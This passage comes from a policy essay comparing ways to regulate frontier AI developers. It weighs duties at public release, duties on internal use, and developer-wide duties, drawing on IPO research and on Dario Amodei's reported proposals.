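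Lighter duties at release would let customers have new models sooner and would place little burden on regulators. But customers would lose some protection, and strangers exposed to internal models would gain nothing. The evidence on IPOs also suggests that lighter duties might have little effect on developers' choices. Making the duties more predictable would be better, for example by setting a fixed review period and publishing the grounds on which a government can withdraw a model. But laboratories could try to game published benchmarks, as Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in the Axios article.

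If a legislature lightens duties for some developers, it should heed Georgiev's objection and set an end date. A small laboratory might deserve to file simpler reports in its first two years, but not indefinitely as its models become more capable.

Heavier duties on internal use would apply where most of the 2026 incidents happened. According to a research brief from Columbia Business School, securities scholars have similarly concluded that private markets may need different rules as they attract more capital. But heavier duties would slow research, including research on safeguards, and regulators would hold more secrets. Developers and regulators would also keep arguing about when testing becomes use.

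A legislature could also overcorrect by regulating unreleased models more strictly than released ones. If the law required monthly audits only of unreleased models, a developer could escape them by releasing a model before it was ready. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days carries a little of this risk, because it leaves sales unrestricted and selling the new model would be an obvious use for the idle chips. A law with such a wait should also restrict public release during that period.

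Amodei's proposals have moved towards covering internal use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted governments to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety standards. A developer could have obeyed such a rule by keeping a failed model for its own staff. His November proposals close part of that gap by adding risk assessments for internal training runs.

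Attaching duties to the developer removes the incentive to keep models inside most completely, because the company cannot avoid those duties either by keeping a model internal or by releasing it. For every model it ran, it would have to maintain containment, report incidents and undergo audits. The main drawback is that any rule based on a company's size treats careful and careless developers much the same.

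Entity-based thresholds would also give developers an incentive to stay below them. Ewens, Xiao and Xu showed that companies adjust their finances to avoid size-based rules, and a laboratory could likewise hold its research spending just under the limit. Ewens doubts that companies would do this indefinitely, because they want to grow. That should apply even more strongly to frontier AI developers, who would soon fall behind if they capped their spending.

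The third approach is the best basis for a law, and how strict the containment and audits are should depend on what a model can do and reach. A few duties could still apply only from release, such as telling customers about a model's limits and filtering harmful requests from the public. These would make release somewhat more expensive, but a developer that had already tested and monitored the model and paid for an audit would have much less left to do.
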